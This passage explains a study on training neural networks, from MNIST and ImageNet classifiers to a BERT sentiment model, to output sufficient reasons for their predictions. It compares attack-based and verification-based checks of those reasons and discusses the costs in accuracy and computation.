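| Network and images | Average share of the input in the reason | Reasons that withstood an attack | Change in accuracy |
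|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network, MNIST | 1.42% | 99.28% | +0.15% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 12.99% | 90.43% | −1.96% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs | 0.46% | 80.88% | −4.7% |

A sufficient reason for an MNIST classification has about 11 pixels. On ImageNet, producing a reason took about 0.0001 seconds, compared with about two to four and a half minutes for the methods that search for a reason after training.

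This method does not prove that a reason is sufficient, because an attack can fail to change the class even when a counterexample exists. On ImageNet, the attacks succeeded against about one reason in five. The reasons also may not be minimal, because training only discourages long ones.

Attacks may also be a much weaker test than verification. In this study, 97.5% of the reasons that Anchors gave for MNIST withstood attacks of up to 0.12. When Bassan and colleagues used verification, only 25% of Anchors' MNIST reasons were sufficient, even though pixels could change by just 0.01. The two studies used different networks, so the test may not explain the whole difference.

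The reasons depend considerably on the replacement values. On MNIST, random values produced reasons containing 0.65% of the pixels, and 99.11% of these reasons preserved the class on random replacements. Setting the free pixels to zero produced reasons containing 23.69% of the pixels, and 96.52% of these reasons preserved the class, but accuracy fell by 1.26%. Bassan and colleagues suggest that this is because a fixed baseline exposes the network to more unusual inputs.

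They also trained BERT, a language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. When mask tokens replaced the words outside a reason, the reasons contained 29% of the text on average, and 98% of them preserved the class. With random words instead, the reasons contained 50% of the text on average, and 96% preserved the class. Accuracy fell by less than 1% in both cases.

The length of the reasons also depends on how heavily training penalises it. With almost no penalty, the MNIST reasons contained half the pixels. The researchers think this happened because about half the scores start above 0.5 at random, and training with so small a penalty does little to change them.

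A bank would have to retrain its existing network to explain it with this method, and the retrained network might decide some applications differently. Training this way also takes at least twice as much computation. But if the network is small enough for a verifier, a single query could check whether one of its reasons is sufficient, whereas the deletion algorithm needs at least one query per feature.
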